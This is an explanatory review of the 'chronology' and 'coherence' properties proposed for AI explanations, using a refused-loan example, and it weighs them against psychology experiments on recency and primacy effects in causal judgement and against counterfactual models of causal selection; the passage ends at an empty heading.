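# Chronology and coherence in AI explanations: citing recent causes and fitting what the user believes

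## What the two properties say and where they come from

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, have proposed chronology and coherence as properties of good explanations. Chronology means favouring the more recent causes of a decision when its causes occurred at different times. Coherence means agreeing with what the explainee, the person who receives the explanation, already knows and believes. Both ideas began as findings about how people explain things to one another, and computer scientists later adopted them as advice for designing explanations.

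Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, illustrate chronology with a hypothetical loan application. The applicant has three loans, and the lender will not grant a fourth until she repays one of them. All three count equally against her, so the lender could cite any of them as the reason for the refusal. Sokol and Flach expect her to find it more natural to hear that the newest loan is the problem, but they did not test this on borrowers. They cite Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, as the source for this preference.

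### The checklist and its definitions

The Fact Sheets are a checklist for explanation methods, the algorithms that produce explanations of a model's output. Sokol and Flach collected the properties that other authors had asked for or relied on without saying so, merged those that differed only in name, and sorted the resulting list into five groups. Functional requirements cover the kinds of model and data that a method can handle. Operational requirements cover how people use the method and what they need to know beforehand. Usability requirements cover what makes an explanation feel natural and easy to follow. Safety requirements cover leaks of private data, misuse and instability. Validation requirements cover the user studies or synthetic experiments used to test a method. The checklist has 36 entries, eleven of them under usability, and anyone who builds or deploys a method can fill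 in a sheet for it.

Soundness and completeness are the first two usability entries. Soundness is how truthfully an explanation describes the model, which much of the literature calls faithfulness or fidelity. If a lender's model turns people down for a foolish reason, a sound explanation gives that reason. Soundness matters most for post-hoc explanations, which come from a second model or procedure added to account for the first. A designer can run both on the same inputs and measure how closely their outputs agree, for instance with a rank correlation. Sokol and Flach hold that soundness does not apply when the predicting model is its own explanation, as when a bank publishes the weights of a linear scoring formula, because there is no separate explanation that could diverge from the model.

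In the checklist, completeness is how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it. One measure is support, the number of cases the explanation applies to divided by the total number of cases. If "refused because three loans are outstanding" held for 150 of 1,000 applications on file, its support would be 0.15. Kulesza and colleagues use the word differently. In their experiments on song recommendations, which Miller reports, they called an explanation complete when it identified all the underlying causes. By that standard, an explanation that cites only one of the three loans is incomplete.

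Chronology is the sixth usability entry. It applies only when some of the reasons are ordered in time, and it is based on the claim that users prefer more recent events as causes in such cases. A designer can meet it with little effort by going through the data set by hand, marking the features that have a date and putting them in order.

Coherence, the seventh property, requires more of the system. Many users already have a mental model of the domain, such as a picture of how lending, diagnosis or music recommendation works, and that model may be wrong. An explanation is coherent when it is consistent with the user's model. Sokol and Flach point out that a system can achieve this only if it holds some representation of that model. A system without one might still produce an explanation that a given borrower agrees with, but only by luck.

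They distinguish two depths of mental model. People with a functional model know how to deal with a thing but not how it works inside, while people with a structural model understand in detail how and why it works. A borrower who has learned that paying down debt gets applications accepted has a functional model of the lender's system. An analyst who knows which variables enter the score and how they combine has a structural one. An explanation can contradict the analyst's model but not the borrower's, because the borrower's model contains less to contradict.

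All of this matters more when the decision surprises the user. When the decision matches what the user expected, Sokol and Flach think the reasoning behind it will mostly go unexamined, unless it is inconsistent with itself or conflicts with general knowledge. They connect this with confirmation bias, the tendency to ignore information that conflicts with one's beliefs. After an unexpected decision, the user compares the explanation with her mental model to see where they differ, and the explainer needs to identify and resolve that difference. They conclude that people more readily accept an explanation whose arguments fit their beliefs. This makes coherence attractive to designers but also risky, since people can accept an explanation that misdescribes the system. The checklist includes a partial safeguard in its entry on novelty, which is that an explanation should stay consistent with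 the user's mental model as long as that model is correct. Because coherence is so subjective, Sokol and Flach also say that every explanation should at least respect universal rules such as the ordering of numbers. For example, it should never tell an applicant that her income of 30,000 exceeds a threshold of 40,000.

Coherence depends on personalisation, which Sokol and Flach rank as the hardest of their criteria to satisfy. One precedent is Cawsey's EDGE, an explanation program from the early 1990s that Miller describes. EDGE kept a record of what its users knew and how expert they were. It asked them directly whether they knew something, or inferred this from their requests for clarification. Cawsey tested it on only a few people and made no formal comparison. EDGE also tracked users' knowledge, and their mistaken beliefs may be harder to uncover with direct questions.

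Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular post-hoc method. LIME explains a single prediction by sampling data points around the case, collecting the model's prediction for each, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Under soundness, they call for three separate error measurements: close to the case, close to the nearest decision boundary, and over the whole data set. They write only one line each for chronology and coherence, stating that LIME does not account for them.

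### Why an explanation has to leave causes out

Explanations need a rule like chronology because they can't list every cause. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a short story for an experiment, in which a Mr Jones dies on his way home when a truck hits his car. The teenage truck driver had taken drugs. Mr Jones had gone through a yellow light, and depending on the version, he had either chosen an unusual route for the view along the beach or set off a little early. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but Miller reports that the psychologist Denis Hilton found a causal chain in it of over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. No one asking why Mr Jones died would want to hear them all. The causes of real events run back even further, with no obvious stopping point, in principle to the Big Bang, yet adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest without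 listing every cause.

Causal selection means choosing one or a few of an event's many causes to cite as "the" cause. The philosopher N. R. Hanson, whom Miller quotes, imagined a road death that a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. None of them is wrong, so truth alone cannot settle which cause to cite. John Stuart Mill concluded that the choice is essentially arbitrary, but people tend to choose in similar ways, which suggests that they follow common criteria. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, faulty seals and atmospheric oxygen were both possible explanations. Oxygen was certainly a cause, while Hilton treats the seals as only a likely one. The seals still seem like the better explanation, because oxygen is present at every launch and the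 listener takes it for granted.

The refused loan has the same structure. All three answers are true, so choosing between them requires another criterion, which could be recency. Miller also lists abnormality and intention among the criteria that people use, and these can favour a different answer. If the oldest of the applicant's loans had an extortionate interest rate, she might well think of that one first.

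### From psychology to explainable AI

Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 social science publications. He released a first version of the survey in 2017, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2019. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. *Explainable AI*, a 2017 companion paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, offered some rough evidence for this. They found 17 on-topic papers in the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI, and only one had built an explanation algorithm on findings from social science. They described this small sample only as illustrative.

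Miller's survey divides the mental work of explaining into three steps. In causal connection, a person works out what the causes were, partly by imagining how things would have gone if some event had turned out differently. In explanation selection, she picks the few causes worth mentioning. In explanation evaluation, the explainee decides whether the result is satisfactory. Hilton distinguishes two ways a candidate cause can drop out of this process. Discounting happens early, when new information makes it less likely that the candidate was a cause at all. Backgrounding happens later, when the candidate remains a cause but nobody needs to hear about it, like the oxygen around the Challenger.

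Recency affects the first two steps, searching for causes and selecting among them. In experiments from 1990 that the survey cites, people searching for causes imagined recent events not happening more readily than earlier ones. When selecting, people prefer proximal causes, which are close to the outcome, to distal causes, which are further back. Coherence affects evaluation, and here Miller relies mainly on Paul Thagard, whose theory of explanatory coherence gives seven principles for how explanations relate to prior belief.

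All of this research is about people. To apply it to machines, Miller assumes that when a system explains its own decision, the causes are already certain and do not have to be inferred. That is optimistic when the explanation comes from a separate procedure such as LIME, which can only estimate what caused the decision.

The checklist also changes the ideas a little. Miller and colleagues write that people prefer proximal causes but will trace back through a nearby event to a more distant one if the distant event was a human action or was abnormal. The checklist's entry on chronology leaves out these exceptions. It also treats "recent" and "proximal" as the same thing, although closeness to an outcome can mean closeness in time or in a causal chain. When someone flips a light switch, a current runs to the lamp and the lamp comes on, and the current is nearer to the light than the flip in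 both senses. The applicant's loans form no such chain. The newest is closest in time to the refusal, but the first loan did not cause it, and each of the three bears directly on the refusal. Evidence about causal chains therefore does not necessarily apply to her case.

"Coherence" has also changed meaning. One of Thagard's principles requires the propositions that explain something to cohere with what they explain. Miller moves from there to agreement with the listener's prior beliefs, which is the sense Sokol and Flach mostly use. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) instead applies the term to the explainee's mental model, which is coherent once she finds no more contradictions in it. Agreement among an explanation's own parts is best treated separately, as internal coherence.

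### Different kinds of property

Soundness, coherence and chronology differ in kind, even when they appear in the same list. Soundness is about how well an explanation matches the system, so it doesn't depend on who is listening. Coherence depends on what the listener believes, so the same explanation can be coherent to the borrower and incoherent to the analyst. Chronology is a rule for choosing among causes, so it can be applied only after someone has established what the causes are.

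*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, draws part of this distinction in its list of twelve properties. It classes correctness, its name for soundness, as a property of an explanation's content and summarizes it as "nothing but the truth". It classes coherence, which it treats as plausibility, as a property related to the user, and argues that researchers can and should evaluate the two separately. Chronology is not among the twelve, even though the review cites Miller for several of the others.

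If the lender's model refused the applicant because she had three loans outstanding, citing any of the three is sound, and chronology only selects the newest. If the model refused her because of where she lives, citing the newest loan is unsound, however recent it is and however readily she believes the explanation. Citing a real cause can also mislead her, though less seriously. An applicant who hears only about her newest loan may conclude that the older two do no harm, or that she has to repay the newest, when repaying the smallest would help just as much. Citing only one of three equal causes makes this mistake easy, and Miller advises designers to keep in mind what people could infer from an explanation, correctly or incorrectly, beyond its literal content.

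## When people cite the latest event and when they cite an earlier one

The advice to cite recent causes draws on what psychologists call the recency effect, or the temporal order effect. When several independent events lead to an outcome, people tend to single out the latest one, whether they are asked what could have gone differently, who is to blame or what the cause was. Researchers have reproduced the effect many times since 1990, mostly with short stories about games of chance. With other kinds of events, it often weakens or disappears, and sometimes people tend to pick the earliest event instead, which is called a primacy effect.

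### Coins, cards and exam questions

The best-known demonstration comes from a 1990 paper by the psychologists Dale Miller (not the computer scientist who wrote the survey) and Saku Gunasegaram. Their participants read about two people, Jones and Cooper, who each toss a coin and each win £1,000 if the coins match. Jones goes first and tosses a head. Cooper then tosses a tail, so neither wins anything. *The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been* (Byrne, Culhane and Tasso, 1995) reports that more than 80% of these participants found it easier to imagine Cooper tossing a head than Jones tossing a tail. Participants also expected Cooper to feel more guilt, and *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues) reports that 92% thought Jones more likely to blame Cooper than the reverse. The rules of the game don't support these judgements,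 because both tosses were chance and a different result from either player would have won the money for both.

Miller and Gunasegaram found the same pattern with exam questions. In one study, participants played students who read an article and guessed which questions a teacher would ask about it. The teacher's questions did not match their guesses, and participants criticized the teacher less when the teacher had written the questions before they guessed rather than afterwards. In another study, participants played teachers and picked easier questions for a student who had already finished studying than for one who had not yet started. Miller and Gunasegaram presumed that a teacher who acts last has more reason to fear blame for a bad result. If they were right, the pattern affects how people act as well as how they judge others.

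The tendency also appears in much simpler tasks. *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations* (Segura and McCloy, 2003) describes an experiment in which people saw the letters "xf" and had to change one quickly. They tended to change the "f". Some psychologists conjecture that the same habit explains why coaches put their fastest runner last in a relay.

The coin story mentions Cooper last, so the effect might come from the order of telling. *The temporality effect in counterfactual thinking about what might have been* (Byrne, Segura and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on a similar game in which two players have to draw cards of the same colour. Some versions of the story described the later draw first. Participants still tended to "undo" the later draw, meaning that they imagined it going differently, so the order of events mattered and the order of telling did not. Causal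 judgements may work differently. In four experiments with college students, reported in *Crediting Causality*, Spellman (1997) found that causal judgements could depend on the order in which people learned about events as well as the order in which the events occurred. The order in which an explanation lists causes may therefore matter too, even if it dates every cause.

The effect also depends on what happened before the two events. In the 1995 paper by Byrne and colleagues, 75 students in Dublin read about a television card game that stops for a technical fault just after the first player, Jones, has drawn a black card. The game restarts and Jones draws again. In the version 39 of the students read, he draws black a second time, the other player, Brady, draws red, and they lose. Of these students, 59% undid Brady's draw and 23% undid Jones's. In the version the other 36 read, Jones draws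 red after the restart and Brady draws black. Of these students, 44% undid Brady's draw and 42% undid Jones's. Brady acts last in both versions, so the effect cannot simply come from the latest event being freshest in memory. A second experiment, in which the players won, had 94 participants and gave a similar result. When Jones repeated his card, 59% undid Brady's draw and 26% undid Jones's. When he didn't, the figures were 33% and 38%.

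Three students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have repeated some of the early experiments for their bachelor's theses. Nordbø (2023), in *Revisiting Temporality Effect*, preregistered two replications, publicly fixing the plan before collecting data. The coin-toss replication gave the original results for undoing, guilt and blame. The replication with a good outcome gave the original result for undoing, but not for the relief that participants expected each player to feel. The difference in relief between the two versions was not statistically reliable in 1995 either. Killingberg (2023) preregistered a coin-toss replication with 211 participants and a replication of a 2002 experiment with 664, and found the recency effect in both. Eriksen also ran two replications and found the expected pattern for undoing, guilt and blame. All three students had the same supervisor,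 so their theses may not be fully independent, and student theses do not go through journal peer review. Still, the basic effect looks solid, and Killingberg's samples are much larger than those of the 1995 experiments.

Two of the theses also tested when the effect holds. Nordbø added an exploratory experiment in which the effect disappeared and then reversed, and suggested that it may matter whether the players make choices. Killingberg had 327 people read about players drawing from a sack of 30 red and 70 blue marbles, and found that the odds of the possible outcomes influenced which event people undid.

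The wording of a rule may also affect which event people cite. Walsh and Byrne (2004), in *Counterfactual Thinking*, used a game that the players win by drawing different colours. John draws black, then Michael draws black, and they lose. One group of 96 students read that the players would win if one of them, but not both, drew a red card. Of these, 40% imagined a different draw by John, who went first, and 24% imagined a different draw by Michael. Another 47 students read the same rule phrased as needing one black card and one red card. In that group, 32% changed John's draw and 36% changed Michael's. The evidence for a reversal towards the earlier event is modest, because the gap between 40% and 24% is significant only on a one-sided test and the two groups did not differ reliably. If the finding carries over to lending, the way a lender phrases its rule could influence which loan an applicant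 thinks of first.

### Everyday events and unusual ones

Most situations in which people look for causes lack the clear rules and obvious goal of a game. Segura and McCloy gave 132 undergraduates at the University of Málaga a more ordinary story. A housewife called Maria does things at home such as ironing, drinking coffee and cleaning the fridge, then leaves and has a car accident. Each student read a version with three, six or nine activities, then completed a sentence in which Maria thinks she could have avoided the accident if she had not done one of them. The even share in the table below is the share each activity would have received if the answers that named a listed activity had been divided equally among the activities.

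| Activities in the story | Participants | Undid the last activity | Even share | Next most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 42 | 29% | 22% | First activity, 19% |
| Six | 51 | 18% | 11% | Third activity, 17% |
| Nine | 39 | 26% | 8% | Third activity, 10% |

Only the group with nine activities chose the last one reliably more often than each of the others. Segura and McCloy conclude that people need a long list of everyday events before they see it as a sequence. They may be right, but the groups were small, so the study may have lacked the statistical power to detect the effect in the shorter stories. The positive result also rests on few people, since about ten of the 39 students (26%) chose the last activity, compared with about four who chose the third. Most participants did not choose the last activity, even in the nine-activity group. In each group, between 24% and 35%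 of participants gave an answer that was not one of the listed activities.

In their second experiment, Maria did eight household chores and also read a magazine purely for herself. Segura and McCloy thought this "selfish" event departed from a social norm, so they expected people to undo it more often. They varied its position in the list. Among the 117 students, 31% of those told it came first undid it, compared with 19% of those told it came fifth and 40% of those told it came last. The difference between last and fifth was reliable, but the difference between last and first was not. When the unusual event came first, it drew attention away from the latest one, and only 3% undid the final chore.

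Norm violations influence causal judgements even more strongly. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) gave each of 1,283 online participants one of 18 versions of a story. Two employees, Alice and Zoe, sometimes log in to their company's central computer. Nobody knows that the computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever both are logged in at once. Participants then said who caused the email to be sent, choosing from Alice, Zoe, both, neither or not sure.

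When the two women logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of participants answered "both". When Alice logged in at 9:00 and Zoe at 9:30, 40% named Zoe alone and 42.5% still named both. With the order reversed, 47.7% named Alice alone and 36.4% named both. These direct judgements about causation show a recency effect, but a weaker one than one might expect from the coin-toss figures, because fewer than half of participants named only the later person.

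In other versions, the company allowed only Alice to log in during the morning. Zoe broke this rule by logging in at 9:00, and Alice logged in at 9:30. In this case, 62.7% named Zoe alone, 20.6% named both, and 14.7% named Alice alone, down from 47.7% without the rule. The rule was meant to keep someone free to answer the phone, so breaking it had nothing to do with why the email was sent. Reuter and colleagues conclude that the norm violation almost cancelled the effect of timing. Timing may still have had a small effect, since 80.4% named Zoe alone when she broke the rule and Alice logged in at the same moment. However, the difference between 80.4% and 62.7% did not meet the strict significance threshold that Reuter and colleagues set to allow for running many comparisons.

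The researchers also varied how good or bad the outcome was. When the two logins deleted emails with important customer information, many more people answered that neither woman was the cause. That share rose from 11.1% to 43.2% when the logins were simultaneous and no rule was broken, and from about 10% to 37.3% when Alice logged in first and Zoe second. So explanations involving somebody's actions depend on more than the tendency to name the later person. People may resist naming anyone as the cause of harm that no one could have foreseen.

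### How the events depend on one another

Neither coin toss caused the other, and the same is true of Alice's and Zoe's logins. Reuter and colleagues call such a series a "temporal chain". The events occur in order and jointly produce the outcome, but none causes another, and the last would not be expected from the one before. In their example, the mother feeds the family fish in the morning, the children feed it in the afternoon and the father feeds it in the evening, and it dies from eating too much. In an unfolding chain, by contrast, each event causes the next, as when a row of dominoes falls.

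In 1987, Wells, Taylor and Turtle reported a primacy effect in chains where each event leads to the next. According to Gerstenberg and colleagues, their story described a man who arrived late after such a chain, and participants rated the earliest event as a greater cause of his lateness than any later one. But Gerstenberg and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by N'gbala and Branscombe, which found that later events in a causal chain can seem more important.

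Whether the events are human actions also seems to matter. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people tended to prefer the more recent cause in an unfolding chain of physical events. If the more distant cause was a human action, people traced the outcome back through the nearer cause to that action. For example, someone explaining a house fire would tend to cite the burning curtain if a faulty wire had lit it, but the person responsible if someone had set it alight. The preference for recent physical causes is hard to reconcile with the primacy effect that Wells and colleagues reported, though the studies used different stories and questions, either of which could account for the difference.

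In an opportunity chain, an earlier event makes it possible for a later one to cause the outcome. Reuter and colleagues give the example of a man who lights a fire in a forest, which allows a gust of wind to spread smoke everywhere. They also report a 2007 study of such chains by McClure and colleagues, in which people judged the later event to be the cause when both events were physical, but judged both to be causes when both were human actions. In the story about Alice and Zoe, which is also a sequence of two human actions, many participants instead named only the later one. Reuter and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the difference.

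Miller's survey describes two further types of causal chain from Hilton's classification. In a coincidental chain, one event leads to another on this occasion but would not generally do so. In a pre-emptive chain, either of two events would be enough to cause the outcome, but one does so first. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe a case of this kind from a 2003 study by Mandel. Someone swallows poison that is certain to kill him, but he dies in a car crash first. People selected the crash as the cause of death.

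| Type of chain | How the events are related | Example | Preference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Independent events jointly produce the outcome, in any order | Three members of a family each feed a fish, which dies of overfeeding | The latest event in the coin toss; the latest or both in the experiment by Reuter and colleagues |
| Unfolding | Each event causes the next | A row of dominoes falls | Mixed: the earliest event for Wells and colleagues; for Hilton and colleagues, the more recent of two physical causes, but an earlier cause if it was a human action |
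| Opportunity | An earlier event allows a later one to produce the outcome | A man lights a forest fire and the wind spreads the smoke | The later of two physical events; both of two human actions |
| Coincidental | One event leads to another this time, but not in general | Mr Jones takes an unusual route home and meets the truck | None of these studies tested it as a separate type |
| Pre-emptive | One event produces the outcome before another can | A poisoned man dies in a car crash | The crash, which came later |

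Some real cases fit more than one row. Segura and McCloy treated Maria's activities as a temporal chain, but they could also count as a coincidental one, because her ironing contributed to the accident only by affecting when she left the house. This might partly explain why the recency effect was weaker there than in the coin toss, where both players' results directly decide the outcome.

As Sokol and Flach describe them, the three loans in the refused-loan example are most like a temporal chain. But if the borrower took out the second loan to keep up with payments on the first, and the third to keep up with payments on the second, the loans would form an unfolding chain. She might well say that her trouble began with the first loan, and the experiment by Wells and colleagues gives some reason to expect that answer. The dates are the same either way, so a system that stores only the date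 of each loan could not distinguish the two cases.

### When one event was already enough

Whether people favour the later event also depends on whether each event was necessary for the outcome. The largest body of evidence on this question is a set of five experiments published in 2021, with 5,507 participants. The experiments compared ordinary cases with cases of overdetermination, where an event was enough for the outcome but not necessary for it. In ordinary cases people showed a recency effect, favouring the later event. They were more inclined, for example, to say that a basketball team's last basket caused it to win than that its first one did. In overdetermined cases people showed a primacy effect, favouring the earlier event.

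Each of the applicant's three loans is necessary for the refusal, since repaying any one would lift it, but none is enough by itself. The mismatched coins have the same structure, since changing either one would have produced a win. A different lender might refuse anyone who has ever missed a payment. If an applicant had missed two, either would have been enough to rule her out. The 2021 experiments suggest that people would tend to cite the earlier one, whereas a designer following chronology as the Fact Sheets state it would cite the later one. Participants in those experiments didn't judge loan applications, so this prediction is an extrapolation, as is applying the coin-toss result to the three loans.

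In a related study of responsibility, Gerstenberg and colleagues asked 41 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much blame or credit each athlete deserved in 32 teams trying to qualify for the Olympics. Each team had three athletes, who performed one after another and scored between 0 and 10 points each. The team needed 15 points in total. The third athlete could not change the result if the first two had together scored 4 points or fewer, which made failure certain, or 15 or more, which had already qualified the team.

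In some teams, all three athletes had identical scores, so only their order could explain a difference in their ratings. When a loss was already certain, the third athlete received about 2 points less blame than the average of the other two. When the result was still open, the difference was only 0.1. For wins, the third athlete received 2.8 points less credit than the others when the result was certain and 0.7 points less when it was open. Athletes who went last were therefore held less responsible when their performance could no longer change the outcome. When it still could, there was no sign that going last brought much extra blame or any extra credit.

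In a second experiment, this discount depended on what the athlete knew. When the athletes performed at the same time, without knowing one another's results, participants did not discount the last score they saw, even though the earlier scores had already decided the outcome. They discounted the third athlete's performance only if she had known that the outcome was certain.

The man in Mandel's study would have died of the poison, but a crash killed him first. People may cite the crash because it actually caused his death, not because it came later, so the case need not contradict the primacy effect. Results from pre-emptive chains like this one are therefore weak support for a general rule about citing recent causes.

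### Undoing an event and preferring an explanation

These experiments measured several different things. Many asked participants to undo an outcome by changing one event. Others asked who would feel guilty or blame the other, how much each event had contributed, or who had caused the outcome. The questions are not interchangeable, because although their answers often agreed, they differed in several experiments.

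In the experiment by Walsh and Byrne, the students who read the rule about one red card imagined the first player drawing a different card more often than the second. But when asked who would feel more guilt, 70% of the same group chose the second player and 10% the first. The 2021 experiments found a similar split between imagining alternatives and judging causes. People tended to imagine an alternative to the more recent event whatever the causal structure, yet in overdetermined cases they judged the earlier event to be the cause. A designer who used the alternatives people imagine to predict their causal judgements would be wrong in those cases.

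Mandel suggests that such differences may arise because people look for an event that was sufficient to produce an outcome when they want to know what caused it, and for an event that was necessary when they want to know how it could have been prevented. If he is right, an applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may need a different kind of answer from one who asks "What could I have done to be accepted?", and research on undoing applies most directly to the second question.

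Judging what caused an event can also differ from preferring one explanation of it. Reuter and colleagues distinguish a causal report, which states what brought something about, from a causal explanation. They asked "who caused" the email because they wanted a report. They say that McClure and colleagues, and Hilton and colleagues in an earlier study, explicitly asked people to select explanations. McClure and colleagues also linked the quality of an explanation to how relevant it is in a conversation.

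Studies of how people choose explanations come closest to what designers need to know, and they only partly support citing the most recent cause. People favoured the more recent cause in chains of physical events. In the unfolding chains that Hilton and colleagues tested, people chose an earlier cause when it was a human action. In the opportunity chains that McClure and colleagues tested, they gave weight to both events when both were human actions. Taking out a loan is a human action, so neither result clearly favours citing the applicant's newest loan.

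The Fact Sheets entry therefore goes beyond its evidence when it says that users will prefer explanations that cite recent causes. The evidence is that people tend to mentally undo or blame the latest of several independent events. The entry may be right about the applicant with three loans, whose case is more like the coin toss than a row of dominoes. But people in the coin-toss studies were judging what happened to two strangers in a game. The applicant has just received a decision about herself, and she may care more about which loan she can afford to repay than about which came last.

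## How imagined alternatives produce both patterns

A good theory of these judgements should explain both the recency effect and the primacy effect. The simplest test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test can't explain either effect, because it makes both coin tosses equal causes of the loss and all three loans equal causes of the refusal. Psychologists have developed two accounts in which some causes can matter more than others. In the older one, an event's importance depends on how much it changed the odds of the outcome when it happened. In the newer one, it depends on how strongly the event and the outcome are correlated across many imagined versions of the story.

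### Crediting each event with the change it made

In her crediting causality account, Spellman proposed that people take events in order and judge how much each one changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. They then assign causality according to the relative size of those changes.

Gerstenberg and colleagues apply this to the coin toss. Before anyone tosses, the players have a 50% chance of winning. Jones tosses heads, which leaves the chance at 50% because Cooper's coin will match it half the time. Cooper then tosses tails, which reduces the chance to zero. Only Cooper's toss changed the probability, so it gets all the causal credit for the loss.

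The same procedure can favour an earlier event. In one of Spellman's experiments, people read about a game show in which Allen performs a task, then Barry performs one, and the team wins if Barry succeeds. If Allen does well, Barry gets the easier of two tasks. In one version, Barry has a 90% chance of succeeding at the easier task and a 10% chance at the harder one. If Allen is equally likely to do well or badly, the team starts with a 50% chance of winning, which rises to 90% when Allen does well and to 100% when Barry succeeds. Allen therefore adds 40 percentage points and Barry adds 10. Participants' ratings closely followed these changes in probability.

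Spellman's account also fits cases of overdetermination. If a lender refuses anyone who has ever missed a payment, an applicant's first missed payment makes refusal certain and her second adds nothing, so the first gets all the credit. Spellman reported support for the account in sequences of independent events and causal chains. She rejected the idea that people simply credit whichever event they can most easily imagine going differently, though she thought this ease might affect how they estimate the probabilities.

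### Where the account runs into trouble

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, tested crediting causality with the three-athlete Olympic teams. Before judging responsibility, participants moved a slider after each athlete's score to show how likely the team was to qualify. After two athletes, they gave losing teams an average chance of 4.7% if the team could no longer qualify and 25.7% if it still could. For winning teams, the averages were 96.8% if qualification was already certain and 75.8% if it was not. Participants understood that the third athlete could change almost nothing once the result was certain, so the lower responsibility they assigned her in those cases fits the account.

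But her score still affected how much blame or credit she received, even when it could not change the team's result. When the team had already lost, she received more blame for a low score than for a high one, and when it had already qualified, she received more credit for a high score. Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the game-show data. In some versions, Barry was equally good at both tasks, so Allen's performance made no difference to the team's chances. Participants still rated Allen's contribution to a win higher when he had done well.

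Another difficulty is that the discount vanished when the athletes did not know one another's scores, even when participants read that the athletes had performed one after another. Participants' probability ratings did not differ between the two experiments, so a calculation based only on changes in probability would have produced the same discount in both. Gerstenberg and Lagnado point out that a certain result gives an athlete a reason not to try hard only if the athlete knows about it.

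Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether a contribution would have made a difference in similar situations. For example, a strong last performance could have saved the losing team if the other two athletes had scored a little better. Similarly, in Joseph Halpern and Hana Chockler's formal theory of responsibility, an event is less responsible for an outcome when more changes would have been needed to make it decisive. Under this theory, an applicant's second missed payment keeps some responsibility for the refusal, because it would have been decisive without the first. Gerstenberg and Lagnado concede that their data don't rule out a simpler process, in which people start from an athlete's score and adjust it.

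McCoy, Ullman and colleagues (2012), in *Why blame Bob?*, gave different versions of the coin toss to groups of about 80 people. When the players were in the same room, participants rated how much they expected the first player to blame the second at 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they expected the second to blame the first at 2.42. When the players were in separate rooms and the second did not know the first result, the difference was no longer significant. The probabilities are identical in the two versions, so crediting causality does not explain the change. McCoy and colleagues suggest that people treat the second player as having some control over the coin, as long as she knows which side she needs.

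They also asked people to imagine playing the game themselves. These participants expected the other player to blame them more if they went second, but they did not blame the other player more for going second. Some of the recency effect may therefore come from what people expect others to think. That would make the effect less useful for explaining a refusal to the applicant herself, although an explanation does not have to assign blame.

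### Sampling other ways things could have gone

The newer account, the counterfactual effect size model, makes the idea of "similar situations" precise. Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, illustrate it with a game in which Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first box has one green ball and nine black ones, and the second has four blue balls and six black ones. Alice wins only if both of her balls are coloured. She draws the green ball and a blue one, so she wins. The question is how far she won because of the green ball.

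To answer, people imagine other ways the round could have gone. In each imagined round, they either leave a draw as it was or draw again from the same box. The probability of leaving it alone is called the stability, *s*. The chance that an event X has the value x in an imagined world is then:

S(X = x) = s·δ(x) + (1 − s)·Pr(X = x)

Here δ(x) is 1 if x actually happened and 0 otherwise, and Pr(X = x) is the prior probability, meaning how likely x was to begin with. The imagined rounds therefore combine what happened this time with what usually happens. With a stability of .5, Alice draws the green ball in 55% of imagined rounds (.5 × 1 + .5 × .1), although only one ball in ten is green, and she draws a blue ball in 70% of them.

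The rules of the game then determine whether Alice wins each imagined round. The causal strength of the green ball is the correlation between drawing it and winning. A correlation of 1 means she wins in exactly the rounds where she draws green, and a correlation of 0 means the draw and the win are unrelated. The correlation is about .72 for the green ball and .52 for the blue one, so the green ball, which was the less likely draw, counts as the stronger cause.

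The model's full definition is the average effect on the outcome of changing the cause, adjusted for how much the cause and the outcome vary across the imagined worlds. This equals the correlation between them when nothing influences both. Using the correlation as a shortcut would fail for a borrower whose first loan led her to take out the second, because the first loan would then affect both the second loan and the refusal. Quillien and Lucas use sampling to describe which judgements people will reach, and do not claim that people literally run through samples in their heads.

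McCoy and colleagues found some evidence that people take prior probabilities into account when they imagine alternatives. They told participants that the other player's coin had a 70% or 90% chance of landing heads, but that it had landed tails and lost them the game. Participants blamed the other player more than they did when the coin was fair, and their blame increased with the probability of heads.

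Quillien and Lucas used the same stability for every event, and a value of .73 fitted their experiments best. With equal stabilities, the order of two fair coin tosses would make no difference. The model produces a recency effect only with the added assumption that people tend to keep earlier events as they happened and resample recent ones. Suppose the stability is .9 for Jones's toss and .2 for Cooper's. Jones's toss then lands heads in 95% of imagined worlds, and Cooper's lands tails in 60%. Since Jones's toss almost always lands heads, the result depends almost entirely on Cooper's. The correlation with losing is about .09 for Jones's toss and .90 for Cooper's.

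In this calculation, a recent event that people can easily imagine not happening has the same effect as an improbable one. This explains why the preference can reverse. In earlier experiments that Quillien and Lucas reanalysed, people favoured the less likely of two events when the outcome needed both, and the more likely one when either was enough. If recency works the same way, people should favour the later event when the outcome needs both and the earlier one when either is enough.

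The 2021 experiments on overdetermination tested this more directly by changing what people imagined. The contrast between ordinary and overdetermined cases weakened when participants had to imagine the earlier event going differently, and strengthened when they had to imagine the later event going differently. This is better evidence than a correlation between imagining and judging, because the experimenters controlled which alternative people considered.

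### Estimating the stabilities

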